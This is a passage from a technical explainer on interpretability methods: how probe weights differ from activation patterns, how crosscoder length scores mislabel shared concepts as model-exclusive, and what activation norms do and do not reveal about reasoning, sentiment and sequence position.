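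Haufe and colleagues also derived a formula that converts a filter w into a pattern a:

a = Σₓw / var(s)

Here Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the data from both groups together, and s is the score. In the example, with groups of equal size, Σₓw is (2.67, 0), which correctly puts the signal in the first channel only. But the pattern's length is no better as a measure of strength. Doubling the weights doubles Σₓw but quadruples the variance of the score, so the pattern becomes half as long.

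Haufe and colleagues tested the method on simulated recordings from 64 channels in which the signal made up 10 per cent of the data. Without regularisation, the weights of logistic regression had an average correlation of 0.44 with the true pattern. Two common penalties raised this to 0.65 and 0.76. After conversion, the correlations were between 0.96 and 0.99. Haufe and colleagues argue that regularisation does not make weights interpretable in general, since a simple filter can extract a signal with a complicated pattern and vice versa.

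Neural networks show the same divergence. Pahde and colleagues inserted artificial concepts into images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, so they could find the true direction by comparing the activations for each image with and without the concept. In every one of VGG16's convolutional layers, the weights of a support vector machine separated the examples better than the pattern did, but the pattern was closer to the true direction.

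For two groups, the pattern is the difference in means, up to scale. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* found nearly the same for patterns converted from the weights of 150 probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with a median cosine similarity of 0.99 between the pattern and the difference in means. The weights were far from both, with a median cosine to the pattern of 0.30 in Llama and 0.23 in Qwen. The weights also varied more when the probe was trained on different questions.

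This favours the difference in means for finding where a concept lies, but noise can still distort that vector. Haufe and colleagues point out that a large artefact with only a slight correlation to the label can dominate a pattern. An outlier dimension can likewise dominate a difference-in-means vector, and a probe often gives that dimension less weight. The outlier in the earlier example has a difference of 3.6 and a standard deviation of 36. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, its discriminant weight is only 0.003, compared with 0.1 for each ordinary coordinate.

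### Comparing probes without using their length

Accuracy on texts the probe was not trained on does not depend on the overall scale of its weights and constant. This makes it a fairer basis than the norm for comparing two layers or models, as long as the probes have the same training data and the same procedure for choosing the penalty. Accuracy on the training texts is much less informative. Braun fitted discriminant directions to 1,000 activations per dataset and projected the same activations onto them. The two classes did not overlap even for a poorly steerable behaviour, but with 4,096 coordinates and only 1,000 activations, random labels could have produced an equally clean separation.

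A probe can still reach high held-out accuracy by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. They also gave each word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorising which one belonged to each word. They define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random tags.

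| Probe and layer | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, layer 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The linear probe and the small neural network are equally accurate on layer 1, but the network is much better at memorising. Layer 1 gives slightly higher accuracy than the other layer but lower selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that its accuracy may be higher because word identity is easier to read there.

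That explanation also exposes a weakness of selectivity as a measure of how well a layer represents a concept. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes read from a randomly initialised model instead of a trained one, so control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. A layer could therefore gain selectivity just by losing information about word identity. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike real language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one tag in the control task, so the best way to solve that task is pure memorisation.

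Control tasks remain a standard baseline. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an interpretability survey, describes a version that assigns random labels to inputs. Randomly labelling whole texts is not enough for a concept such as deception, where each text usually appears only once, because nothing a probe learns from those labels carries over to new texts. Any probe will therefore have a held-out control accuracy of about 50 per cent. A more useful control assigns random labels to something that recurs, such as topics or names, and tests the probe on new texts with the same topics or names.

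Accuracy stops being useful when both probes get nearly everything right. A researcher can then express the projections in standard-deviation units, by dividing the scores by their spread within the groups. The toy probe's group averages are 5 apart and the standard deviation within each group is 0.2, so the gap is 25 standard deviations. With weights ten times as long, the gap is 50 and the standard deviation is 2, which gives 25 again. (With two requests per group, the figure only illustrates the arithmetic.)

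Neither measure shows that later layers use the information the probe detects. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, a logistic regression probe was over 93 per cent accurate at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, but steering at the early layers had no effect.

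## A test case: using vector length to decide which model has a concept

A penalty on long weights shortens a probe's vector regardless of what the network represents. Similar penalties affect the vectors that researchers use to compare the concepts in two models. Researchers took a near-zero length to mean that a model lacked the concept, but in the best-studied comparison, the model did have the concept in about two thirds of these cases.

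### A network in which zero does mean absent

Length does have this meaning in the small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained to study superposition, the storage of more features than a space has dimensions. Each input is a list of made-up features, and each feature is either 0 or a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list x into a shorter vector h = Wx, then tries to recover the list:

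x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the vector for feature i. If only feature i is active, with value xᵢ, the network's estimate of that value is ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖²xᵢ + bᵢ). When bᵢ is near 0, the estimate is accurate only if ‖Wᵢ‖ is close to 1. If ‖Wᵢ‖ is 0, the estimate is the same for every value of xᵢ, so the network has stored nothing about the feature.

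With 20 features, five dimensions and no sparsity, the five most important features had norms of about 1 and the other fifteen had norms of about 0. When features were active less often, more of them had norms near 1, and they shared dimensions. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found the same clustering around 0 and 1 in toy networks with 1,000 features, and *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) still uses the norms to count the represented features.

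The norm is informative here because the experimenter knows the features and sets their units, and because the network writes and reads each feature with the same matrix. In a large language model, the true features are unknown, and different weights write and read them. With a separate reading matrix, Wᵢ could be ten times shorter and its reading vector ten times longer for the same output, so a short vector would no longer mean that the feature is weakly represented. A zero vector would still mean that the feature is absent, because no reading vector could recover anything from it.

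But that argument is about the network's own vectors. In a large model, researchers have to estimate the vectors, and an estimate can be zero when the true vector is not. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* reports that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, changes how much superposition its toy networks have. If such a penalty shrinks one of the network's own vectors to zero, the network has lost the feature, whereas a penalty on an estimate doesn't change the model being studied.

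### One dictionary for two models

A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of estimated directions. For each activation h, it gives every dictionary entry j a non-negative value fⱼ, most of them 0, and approximates h as a constant vector plus the sum of fⱼdⱼ, where dⱼ is the entry's output vector. Training reduces the squared error plus a sparsity penalty, λ Σ fⱼ‖dⱼ‖, where λ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty includes the length of dⱼ because the autoencoder could otherwise lower it by making the values smaller and the vectors longer. A value of 2 with a vector of length 1 gives the same result as a value of 1 with a vector of length 2 in the same direction, so the length of a single output vector is arbitrary.

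A crosscoder extends the dictionary to two models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it and applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model from which Anthropic had fine-tuned it. Each entry has one value fⱼ for a given text but two output vectors, one for each model. Because both models share fⱼ, the ratio between the two lengths is not arbitrary in the way that a single length is. The penalty becomes

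λ Σ fⱼ(‖dⱼ(base)‖ + ‖dⱼ(chat)‖)

Adding the two lengths in the penalty pushes a small vector toward zero much more strongly than using their joint length, which is the length of the two vectors joined end to end into one list. Suppose the chat vector has length 1 and the base vector has length 0.1. Setting the base vector to zero reduces the sum by 0.1, but reduces the joint length by only about 0.005. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, say that the sum encourages entries that belong to only one model, and that the joint length does not produce them.

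To sort the entries, researchers compare the two lengths. One common score is

½ (1 + (‖d(chat)‖ − ‖d(base)‖) / the larger of the two)

It is 1 if the base vector is zero, 0.5 if the lengths are equal and 0 if the chat vector is zero. The usual cut-off for a "chat-only" entry is 0.9, which means the base vector is at most a fifth as long as the chat vector.

In Claude 3 Sonnet, the entries fell into three clear groups: base-only, shared and chat-only. Each model had between four and five thousand entries of its own, out of a million. The chat-only entries may be concepts that the model learned during fine-tuning, but Lindsey and colleagues could not readily interpret most of the entries exclusive to either model, and they presented the results as preliminary.

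The score also assumes that the two models' activations have about the same scale. If one model's activations were five times as long as the other's, a concept that both represented equally would score 0.9 and count as exclusive, unless the researchers had rescaled the activations first. This matters most for models trained separately. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) uses the score to compare two such models, an ordinary transformer and a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward networks.

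### How a shared concept gets a zero

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, identified two ways in which the penalty can produce a false chat-only entry. They call the simpler one complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, and its entry has the value 1 whenever the concept is present. For a vector of length d and a true strength s, training minimises

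(s − d)² + λd

The best length is s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.6, the penalty shortens each vector by 0.3. The chat vector gets length 0.7 and the base vector gets length 0, so the entry scores 1. With the true strengths it would have scored 0.85, which is outside the chat-only range. The base model's part of the concept ends up in the crosscoder's reconstruction error.

The other problem, latent decoupling, can occur even if the concept is equally strong in both models. A single shared entry with two vectors of length 1 and a value of 1 adds 2λ to the loss. The crosscoder could instead use one entry with only a chat vector and another with only a base vector. Both are active whenever the concept is present, each adds λ, and the reconstruction is identical. The loss is therefore the same whether the crosscoder uses one shared entry or two exclusive ones.

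The split can even save space in the dictionary. Suppose both models represent refusal in response to violent requests, but only the chat model does so for medical questions and only the base model for rude ones. An accurate dictionary would need three entries, a shared one for violent requests and an exclusive one for each of the other cases. Two exclusive entries, each active whenever its model represents refusal, reconstruct the activations just as well at the same penalty. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues saw something similar in synthetic data. When two models had the same concepts but seldom activated them together, the crosscoder represented those concepts as exclusive, in equal numbers for each model.

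### Checking the zeros

Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 73,728 entries on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. It labelled 3,176 entries chat-only. To check them, they used a method called latent scaling, which takes an entry's chat vector d and asks how much of it is present in the base model's activations. For each entry, they found the multiplier β that makes βfᵢd fit the base activations hᵢ as closely as possible, where fᵢ is the entry's value on text i. This is an ordinary least-squares problem with no penalty, and its solution is

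β = Σ fᵢ(hᵢ · d) / (‖d‖² Σ fᵢ²)

They then did the same for the chat activations and divided the base multiplier by the chat multiplier. A ratio near 0 supports the chat-only label, and a ratio near 1 means the concept is equally present in both models. In the shrinkage example, d has length 0.7, so the multipliers are 0.43 and 1.43. Their ratio is 0.3, the concept's true relative strength in the base model, even though the crosscoder's base vector was zero.

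Minder and colleagues repeated the calculation on two parts of the activations to find out why a label was wrong. If the chat vector fits what the other entries failed to reconstruct in the base model, the cause is shrinkage. If it fits the reconstruction, other entries represent the concept, and the cause is decoupling.

Minder and colleagues counted 2,132 of the 3,176 chat-only entries, or 67 per cent, as false because their ratio was above 0.6. This is a lenient test, since the entry in the shrinkage example would pass it with a ratio of 0.3. Decoupling probably explains most of the false entries, because the ratios for the reconstruction error only reached about 0.5. But simple twins were uncommon. The researchers found 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only entry whose vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9, and about 60 per cent of those pairs were mainly active in different contexts.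 So in most false cases, the base model's share of the concept was presumably spread over several entries.

Latent scaling measures the concept only along the chat model's direction. If the base model represents the same concept along a different direction, the ratio will be low and the entry will look chat-specific. So a high ratio can show that a chat-only label is wrong, but a low ratio is weaker evidence that the label is right.

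### Removing the penalty

Minder and colleagues then trained a second crosscoder using a different rule for keeping entries sparse, BatchTopK. The rule keeps the strongest entries in each batch of texts, an average of 100 per text, and sets the rest to zero. An entry's strength is its value times the sum of its two vector lengths. Once an entry is selected, the loss contains only the reconstruction error, so nothing pushes a small but useful base vector to zero. In the shrinkage example, the base vector would keep its length of 0.3. The rule also discourages decoupling, because splitting a shared concept into two entries uses two places instead of one.

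| Models compared | Chat-only or fine-tuned-only entries, with penalty | False | Same label, BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 96% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after further training | 59 | 98% | 0 | – |

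The two Gemma crosscoders captured the difference in behaviour between the base and chat models about equally well. Minder and colleagues added the chat model's part of the dictionary to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. With either crosscoder, this closed about 78 per cent of the gap between the two models' predictions over the first few tokens of a reply. Yet one crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only entries and the other had 134. Both crosscoders compared the same two models, so the difference in counts comes from the estimator.

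They also tested whether the length score picks out the entries that matter for behaviour. They took the 3,176 highest-scoring entries from each crosscoder and compared the top half with the bottom half. With BatchTopK, the top half closed 50 per cent of the gap in early tokens and the bottom half closed 6 per cent. With the penalty, the top half did no better than the bottom half, and sometimes did worse, so the length score was useful only with BatchTopK.

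BatchTopK can err in the opposite direction, leaving a real difference between the models out of the dictionary. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared entry that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2. The dictionary would include it ahead of an exclusive entry that lowers the error by 1.0 in one model. The cut-off of 0.9 is also strict. The BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma had 979 entries with ratios below 0.4, far more than the 134 labelled chat-only. The one for the medical model had 55, although none were labelled chat-only. The penalised crosscoders had 201 and 21 entries below 0.4, respectively. A count of zero exclusive entries therefore does not prove that fine-tuning changed nothing.

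### Small changes and forced zeros

Two papers from 2026 deal with this bias towards shared entries. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) studied ten models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing a false fact or hiding a secret word. Such fine-tuning can change behaviour a lot but activations only slightly, so an ordinary crosscoder gains little by representing the change. Kassem and colleagues reserved 80 per cent of the dictionary for differences and added a loss term for predicting how the two models' activations differ. They still ranked entries by relative length, but only to choose three candidates per model, which they then tested by steering.

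In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, two models from different companies. In an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder, no entry was fully exclusive to one model. Even among the 500 entries most specific to each model, the other model's vector was typically between an eighth and a fifth as long. They therefore fixed some of the vectors at zero before training, so that 5 per cent of the dictionary could serve only Llama or only Qwen. In synthetic data where 102 of 2,048 concepts were exclusive to one model, this design found more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder did, but it usually also produced more false positives.

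The researchers set the zeros in this design, so a zero can't be evidence that a concept is missing. To test for exclusivity, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate an entry's vector, and steered both models. If the translated vector did not have a similar effect, they considered the entry more exclusive. An entry for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions got the highest exclusivity score in Qwen, and steering with it changed Qwen's answers on sensitive topics but had almost no effect on Llama's. They claim only that Qwen has a direction for the concept with no direct linear counterpart in Llama, not that Llama lacks the concept.

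## Cases where length does carry information

The crosscoder comparisons involved two models, and often used vector estimates that a penalty had shortened. Length is easier to interpret when the vectors are plain differences in means from a single model. The best evidence that length carries information comes from research on how long models reason.

### Longer vectors before longer reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and usually write more for harder problems. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this in the activations before the working begins. They ran five models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on MATH, a set of mathematics problems with five difficulty levels. For each problem, they recorded the activation at the marker that opens the model's reasoning. At every layer,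 they averaged the activations for each difficulty level and subtracted the level 1 average from each of the others, which gave four difference-in-means vectors.

The four vectors pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities of around 0.99 in the layer where they were most closely aligned. Their norms rose with difficulty, roughly in proportion to how many more reasoning tokens the model wrote than at level 1.

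Sheng and colleagues then averaged the four vectors and steered with multiples of the average, from −0.2 to 0.2, at every layer and token. On mathematics problems, negative multiples shortened the reasoning and positive ones lengthened it, while the final answers stayed about the same length. The pattern mostly carried over to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The table gives the average number of reasoning tokens on GPQA.

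| Model | −0.2 | −0.1 | No steering | +0.1 | +0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,022 | 5,251 | 6,998 | 7,876 | 8,380 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 886 | 3,910 | 6,366 | 5,927 | 5,137 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 266 | 1,613 | 5,881 | 6,810 | 7,274 |
| QwQ-32B | 6,490 | 7,368 | 8,088 | 8,763 | 9,863 |

The 14B model is an exception because steering in either direction shortened its reasoning, including when it wrote code. The norms of its vectors still rose with difficulty, as they did in the other models.

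The multiples are also hard to translate into vector lengths. Multiples added at successive layers accumulate in the residual stream, so a multiple of 0.2 probably moves the later activations by much more than a fifth of the vector. The experiment shows that the direction affects how long the model reasons, but not that a given vector length corresponds to a given number of tokens.

### What makes the comparison fair

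All four vectors come from the same model, and Sheng and colleagues compared them layer by layer, so the lengths are in the same unit. The vectors also share a token position and a baseline. Since they point the same way, a longer vector means a larger shift of the same kind. A deception vector and a flattery vector from the same layer would also share a unit, but their lengths measure shifts of different kinds. The number of reasoning tokens is a graded outcome that does not depend on how the researchers calculated the vectors. Without it, the increasing lengths would show only that the activations for harder problems lie further from those for the easiest ones.

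The vectors agree in direction partly because they all contain the step from level 1 to level 2. If the four steps between neighbouring levels had equal lengths and were all at right angles to each other, the vectors would still have cosine similarities between 0.50 and 0.87. The measured 0.99 is well above that range, so most of the agreement is probably real. Comparing the separate steps would be a stricter test. Checking for a single outlier dimension that dominates all four vectors would also help, since that could make them nearly parallel by itself.

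The directions do not always agree so well. Sheng and colleagues tested R1-Distill-Llama-8B as a check on other model families, and in a late layer its level 5 vector had a cosine of only 0.90 with its level 2 vector. The level 5 vector's component perpendicular to the level 2 vector is therefore 44 per cent of its full length, so the level 5 vector's norm includes something besides the shared shift.

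### Difficulty or planned length?

The groups differ in difficulty, and harder problems take longer to solve, so the norms could track the model's estimate of difficulty, its plan for how much to write, or some other property of harder problems, such as their topic or wording. The close match with token counts is not enough to distinguish these possibilities, because with only four vectors, any two quantities that rise with difficulty will be strongly correlated.

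Sheng and colleagues also trained a linear probe to predict the number of reasoning tokens for individual problems. Its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.8 with the actual counts, so the activations contain a good deal of information about the length of the reasoning before it starts. But the problems covered all five difficulty levels, and a probe that detected only difficulty would predict reasoning length fairly well. The correlation within a single level would be more informative.

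Another of their experiments suggests that the probe tracks planned length rather than difficulty. They altered 100 everyday questions with an attack that makes models reason for much longer without making their answers less accurate. The probe predicted longer reasoning for the altered versions, although the underlying questions were no harder. However, it may have reacted to the alterations themselves.

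Steering also doesn't rule out that the vector represents perceived difficulty. If the model reasons longer when a problem seems hard, adding a difficulty vector would lengthen the reasoning too. Sheng and colleagues found that negative multiples raise the score of the end-of-reasoning marker, and that steering affects this marker far more than random tokens. But anything that changes the length of the reasoning must eventually change when that marker appears.

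The vector seems to do more than adjust one score. When the researchers doubled the end marker's score directly in the 7B model, the reasoning shrank from 3,393 tokens to 1,013, but the answers grew from 386 tokens to 5,795 and accuracy fell from 92 to 56 per cent. One could keep the problems fixed and ask for either brief or thorough working to separate difficulty from planned length.

### Why projection is safer

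Projecting the four vectors onto their shared direction would give the same ranking as their norms, unless two norms were almost equal. If the vectors' cosines with that direction are all at least 0.99, each projection is within 1 per cent of that vector's norm.

Projection becomes more useful when the groups differ in other ways. Suppose the average activation for a set of geometry problems is 6 units from the level 1 average along the shared direction and 8 units away in a perpendicular direction specific to geometry. The vector from the level 1 average to the geometry average has norm 10. A set of problems that differs from level 1 only by 10 units along the shared direction would have the same norm, but its projection would be 10 while the geometry set's would be 6. Problems easier than level 1 would have a negative projection but a positive norm.

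Sampling error also affects a projection less than it affects length. In the earlier example with 4,096 coordinates and 500 texts per group, it lengthened a vector with a true length of 5 to about 6.4. The projection onto a direction chosen in advance would average 5, with a standard deviation of 0.06. The direction must come from separate data, because one estimated from the same texts would fit their noise.

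### The norm of the whole activation

Aparin and Gaintseva tested whether the norm of a single activation contains information about truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment, using seven models and four datasets. They trained one linear probe on the raw activations, one on the activations divided by their norms, and one on the norms alone. The table gives the accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Dataset | Raw activation | Divided by norm | Norm alone |
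|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 81.6% | 81.1% | 53.8% |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | 84.0% | 83.9% | 53.1% |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 92.5% | 92.4% | 53.4% |
| IMDB (sentiment) | 88.5% | 88.4% | 47.9% |

The other models showed the same pattern. In most of them, last-token norms vary by less than a tenth, so dividing by the norm would change little anyway. Gemma-2-9B-it is a better test because its norms vary far more, and dividing by them still made almost no difference.

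For these concepts, direction distinguishes the two classes and overall length hardly helps. But the probes only sorted texts into two classes, so they did not test intensity. Olah's idea of intensity as scaling is compatible with their results, because it concerns one component of the activation. A concept can become twice as intense while the activation's overall length barely changes. Suppose an activation has a sentiment component of length 2, at right angles to a remainder of length 10. Doubling the sentiment component to 4 increases the angle between the activation and the remainder from 11 to 22 degrees, but lengthens the activation by less than 6 per cent.

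The norm mattered more in Aparin and Gaintseva's steering experiments. Three quarters of the way through each model, they rotated the activations to a chosen cosine similarity with a concept direction, then multiplied them by a factor between 0.9 and 1.2. For a target cosine of 0.7, raising this factor from 1 to 1.2 cut perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of about 1.8. The concept scores varied by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

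Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more capacity for information besides the concept. However, multiplying an activation by 1.2 leaves the proportions within it unchanged, and normalisation removes the factor before the next block uses the activation. The multiplication does increase the activation's size relative to what later blocks add. Turning an activation from a cosine of 0 to 0.7 without lengthening it shrinks everything at right angles to the concept to 71 per cent of its former size, so later additions can more easily outweigh that part. The factor of 1.2 brings it back to 86 per cent. Ordinary addition doesn't shrink that part at all, and at high targets this method did much less damage than turning at a fixed length.

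### Activation norm as a sign of reasoning

In *The Tell-Tale Norm*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that the norm shows how intensively a model is reasoning. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer of several reasoning models, then compared responses that included written-out reasoning with direct answers. In each layer, they defined reasoning features as those most active in the written-out reasoning relative to the direct answers. The activity of the five strongest rose sharply in the last quarter of the layers, as did the activation norm. Across layers, the rank correlation between the norm and the activity of the reasoning features was between 0.84 and 0.88 in four models.

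This correlation is weak evidence, because activations usually get longer with depth whatever the model is doing. Any two quantities that rise with depth have a high rank correlation across layers, and the layer number would probably correlate about as strongly. Comparing norms within a layer avoids this problem. In layer 34 of Qwen3-8B, norms were consistently higher when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. But the two kinds of response also differ in their words and sentence structure, which could affect the norm.

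Zhang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, the difference in squared norm between the two average activations sets upper and lower bounds on the total increase in the reasoning features. The proof relies mainly on Pythagoras' theorem. If reasoning adds a component at right angles to the rest of the average activation, the squared norm grows by the square of that component's length. In the last quarter of the layers, they measured a norm of about 186 for the base component and about 117 for the reasoning component, and the two were nearly at right angles (cosine 0.06). Their sum was about 21 per cent longer than the base component alone. But any other component at right angles would lengthen the activation in the same way, so their result does not show that a long activation is a sign of reasoning.

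Researchers tested whether long activations matter by shrinking those with unusually large norms to a tenth of their length in the last quarter of the layers. For comparison, they did the same to an equal share of randomly chosen tokens. In Qwen3-14B, shrinking 1 per cent of tokens reduced accuracy on GPQA from 58.8 per cent to 11.4 per cent for high-norm tokens and 46.8 per cent for random ones. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, accuracy fell from 50.5 per cent to 47.6 and 48.6 per cent, respectively.

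The high-norm tokens clearly matter in the Qwen model, but not necessarily because their activations are long. Many of them are words like "if", "but" and "so", which connect the steps of an argument. Shrinking a long activation to a tenth of its length is also a larger change than doing the same to a short one.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that factors unrelated to the reasoning features can give tokens large norms, and that the norm does not fully characterise reasoning. In their conference slides, they associate the norms at each layer with a task's subject area, and its difficulty with a different statistic, an amplification ratio. Still, rerunning a layer whenever the norm peaked raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 60 to 70 per cent. This use only requires that the peaks mark places where extra computation helps.

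### Turning and rescaling by the same distance

To compare the importance of direction and length fairly, the changes to each should be equally large. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* meets this condition by moving each activation a fixed distance δ, either by rescaling it or by turning it in a random direction at constant length. For an activation h, this means

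rescaling factor = 1 ± δ/‖h‖, or turning angle = arccos(1 − δ²/(2‖h‖²))

If the norm is 20 and δ is 1, the activation becomes 5 per cent longer or shorter, or turns by about 3 degrees. The experiment applied these changes to every token in layers 8 to 15 of Pythia-410M, where norms are typically 15 to 25.

| δ | Rise in loss, turning | Rise in loss, rescaling | Fall in agreement accuracy, turning | Fall in agreement accuracy, rescaling |
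|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.009 | – | – |
| 5 | 3.757 | 0.700 | 1.6 points | 20.4 points |
| 10 | 7.061 | 3.262 | 12.4 points | 33.5 points |

Loss here measures how badly the model predicts the next token. At the smallest distance, turning the vector increased loss 42.9 times as much as rescaling it did (calculated before rounding). This fits with what normalisation does.

Subject-verb agreement showed the opposite pattern. The test measures how often the model gives a sentence like "The dogs run" a higher probability than "The dogs runs", and the undisturbed model did so 89.5 per cent of the time. At a distance of 5, turning nearly doubled the model's loss but hardly affected its choice between the two sentences. This may be because the sentences in each pair are almost identical, so damage common to both cancels out.

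*Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* instead attributes the effect of rescaling to the link between a token's norm and its depth in the grammatical tree. The correlation between the two is only 0.14, so depth accounts for about 2 per cent of the variance in norms. The norm still contains some grammatical information. A probe given only the norm identified parts of speech with 29.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 16.7 per cent by chance, while a probe given only the direction reached 81.6 per cent.

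The researchers also tried restoring the original attention outputs, which undid 28 per cent of the rise in loss from turning and 15 per cent of the rise from rescaling. Restoring the original normalisation outputs instead undid 14 per cent of the rise from turning and 30 per cent of the rise from rescaling. This suggests that the two kinds of damage spread partly by different routes, although most of the damage remained after either repair.

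The results also depend on the model. OPT-1.3B, which uses standard layer normalisation like Pythia, was again much more sensitive to turning, but restoring attention helped more with the damage from rescaling than from turning. In TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses root-mean-square normalisation, rescaling raised the loss about five times as much as turning at small distances. The paper suggests that the type of normalisation may be responsible, but both types remove a change of scale, so this alone doesn't explain the reversal. The models also differ in other ways, and the same δ is a larger relative change in a model with shorter activations.

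### How the results fit together

Sheng and colleagues measured how far the average activation moves as problems get harder, whereas Aparin and Gaintseva measured how far single activations lie from zero. If harder problems move the average at right angles to a much longer component that all the activations share, the difference vector can double in length while the activations hardly get longer.

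The norm tracks written-out reasoning but not sentiment, possibly because the two concepts change the activation in different ways. Positive and negative reviews probably have sentiment components of similar length that point in opposite directions, so replacing one with the other changes the activation's direction without making it longer. Writing out the reasoning seems to add a component that direct answers mostly lack, and adding a component at right angles to a vector always makes it longer. A norm-only probe might therefore separate emotional texts from neutral ones better than it separates positive from negative.

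The perturbation results measure the damage done by changing a vector's length, which doesn't show that length carries information about the concept. A model can depend on length just to keep the residual stream in balance with later additions. That would explain why length affected fluency in the steering experiments but barely helped to identify the concepts. The amount of damage seems to vary between models, so the figures for Pythia may not hold for Llama or Qwen.

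### When magnitude encodes identity

The "onion" representations that Braun mentions come from *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024). A recurrent network reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps a single running vector as its memory. Csordás and colleagues trained networks to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and then repeat them in order.

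The smallest networks stored each symbol along roughly the same direction wherever it appeared, and used the size of its component to record its position. Suppose symbol A has the direction (1, 0), symbol B has the direction (0, 1), and the network multiplies the first symbol by 1 and the second by 0.1. It then stores "AB" as (1, 0.1) and "BA" as (0.1, 1). To repeat the sequence, it outputs the symbol with the largest component, removes that component and moves on to the next largest. Both sequences contain A once, and its component is ten times larger in "AB" only because A comes first there.

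To check this explanation, Csordás and colleagues tried to replace one symbol in the network's memory with another. They subtracted the old symbol's vector and added the new one's, both at the scale for that position. Networks with 64 memory coordinates then repeated the altered sequence correctly 87 per cent of the time, but only 21 per cent of the time if the scale did not vary properly with position. Edits based on a separate set of directions for each position, or for each pair of neighbouring symbols, worked at most 1 per cent of the time.

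Larger networks used separate directions. With 1,024 coordinates, edits based on a separate set of directions for each position worked essentially every time. The onion edits still worked 94 per cent of the time in those networks, so their success alone does not prove that a network uses an onion code. The case for an onion code in the small networks is convincing because the alternatives failed there.

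Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could develop similar codes when they have to store many features in limited space, but they did not test this. Normalisation would not prevent such codes, because dividing a whole activation by its norm preserves the ratio between a component of 1 and a component of 0.1. Steering could help distinguish these codes from ones in which magnitude represents degree. If magnitude represents degree, small increases in a component should gradually increase the corresponding behaviour, as they did for reasoning length in most of Sheng and colleagues' models. In the onion example, increasing A's component in "BA" would at some point make the network output A first, without making A any more present in the sequence.

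## Separation measured against spread

The length of a difference-in-means vector does not depend on the spread within each group. Several measures account for this, most of them by dividing the length, or its square, by some form of spread.

### Equal lengths, different separation

To calculate the discriminability index, d', project every activation onto the line through the two group means. If m₊ and m₋ are the average projections and s₊ and s₋ are the standard deviations, then

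d' = (m₊ − m₋) / √(½(s₊² + s₋²))

The numerator of d' is the length of the difference-in-means vector, so d' is that length divided by the spread along the vector.

The signal-to-noise ratio uses the squared length, and divides it by the variance in all directions:

signal-to-noise ratio = ‖v‖² / (tr(Σ₊) + tr(Σ₋))

The table compares three made-up concepts whose vectors all have length 5. The last column gives the share of texts that would fall on the wrong side of a cut-off halfway between the means if the projections were normally distributed.

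| Concept | Standard deviation along the vector | Total variance in each group | d' | Signal-to-noise ratio | Texts on the wrong side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 100 | 5 | 0.125 | 0.6% |
| B | 5 | 100 | 1 | 0.125 | 31% |
| C | 1 | 2,500 | 5 | 0.005 | 0.6% |

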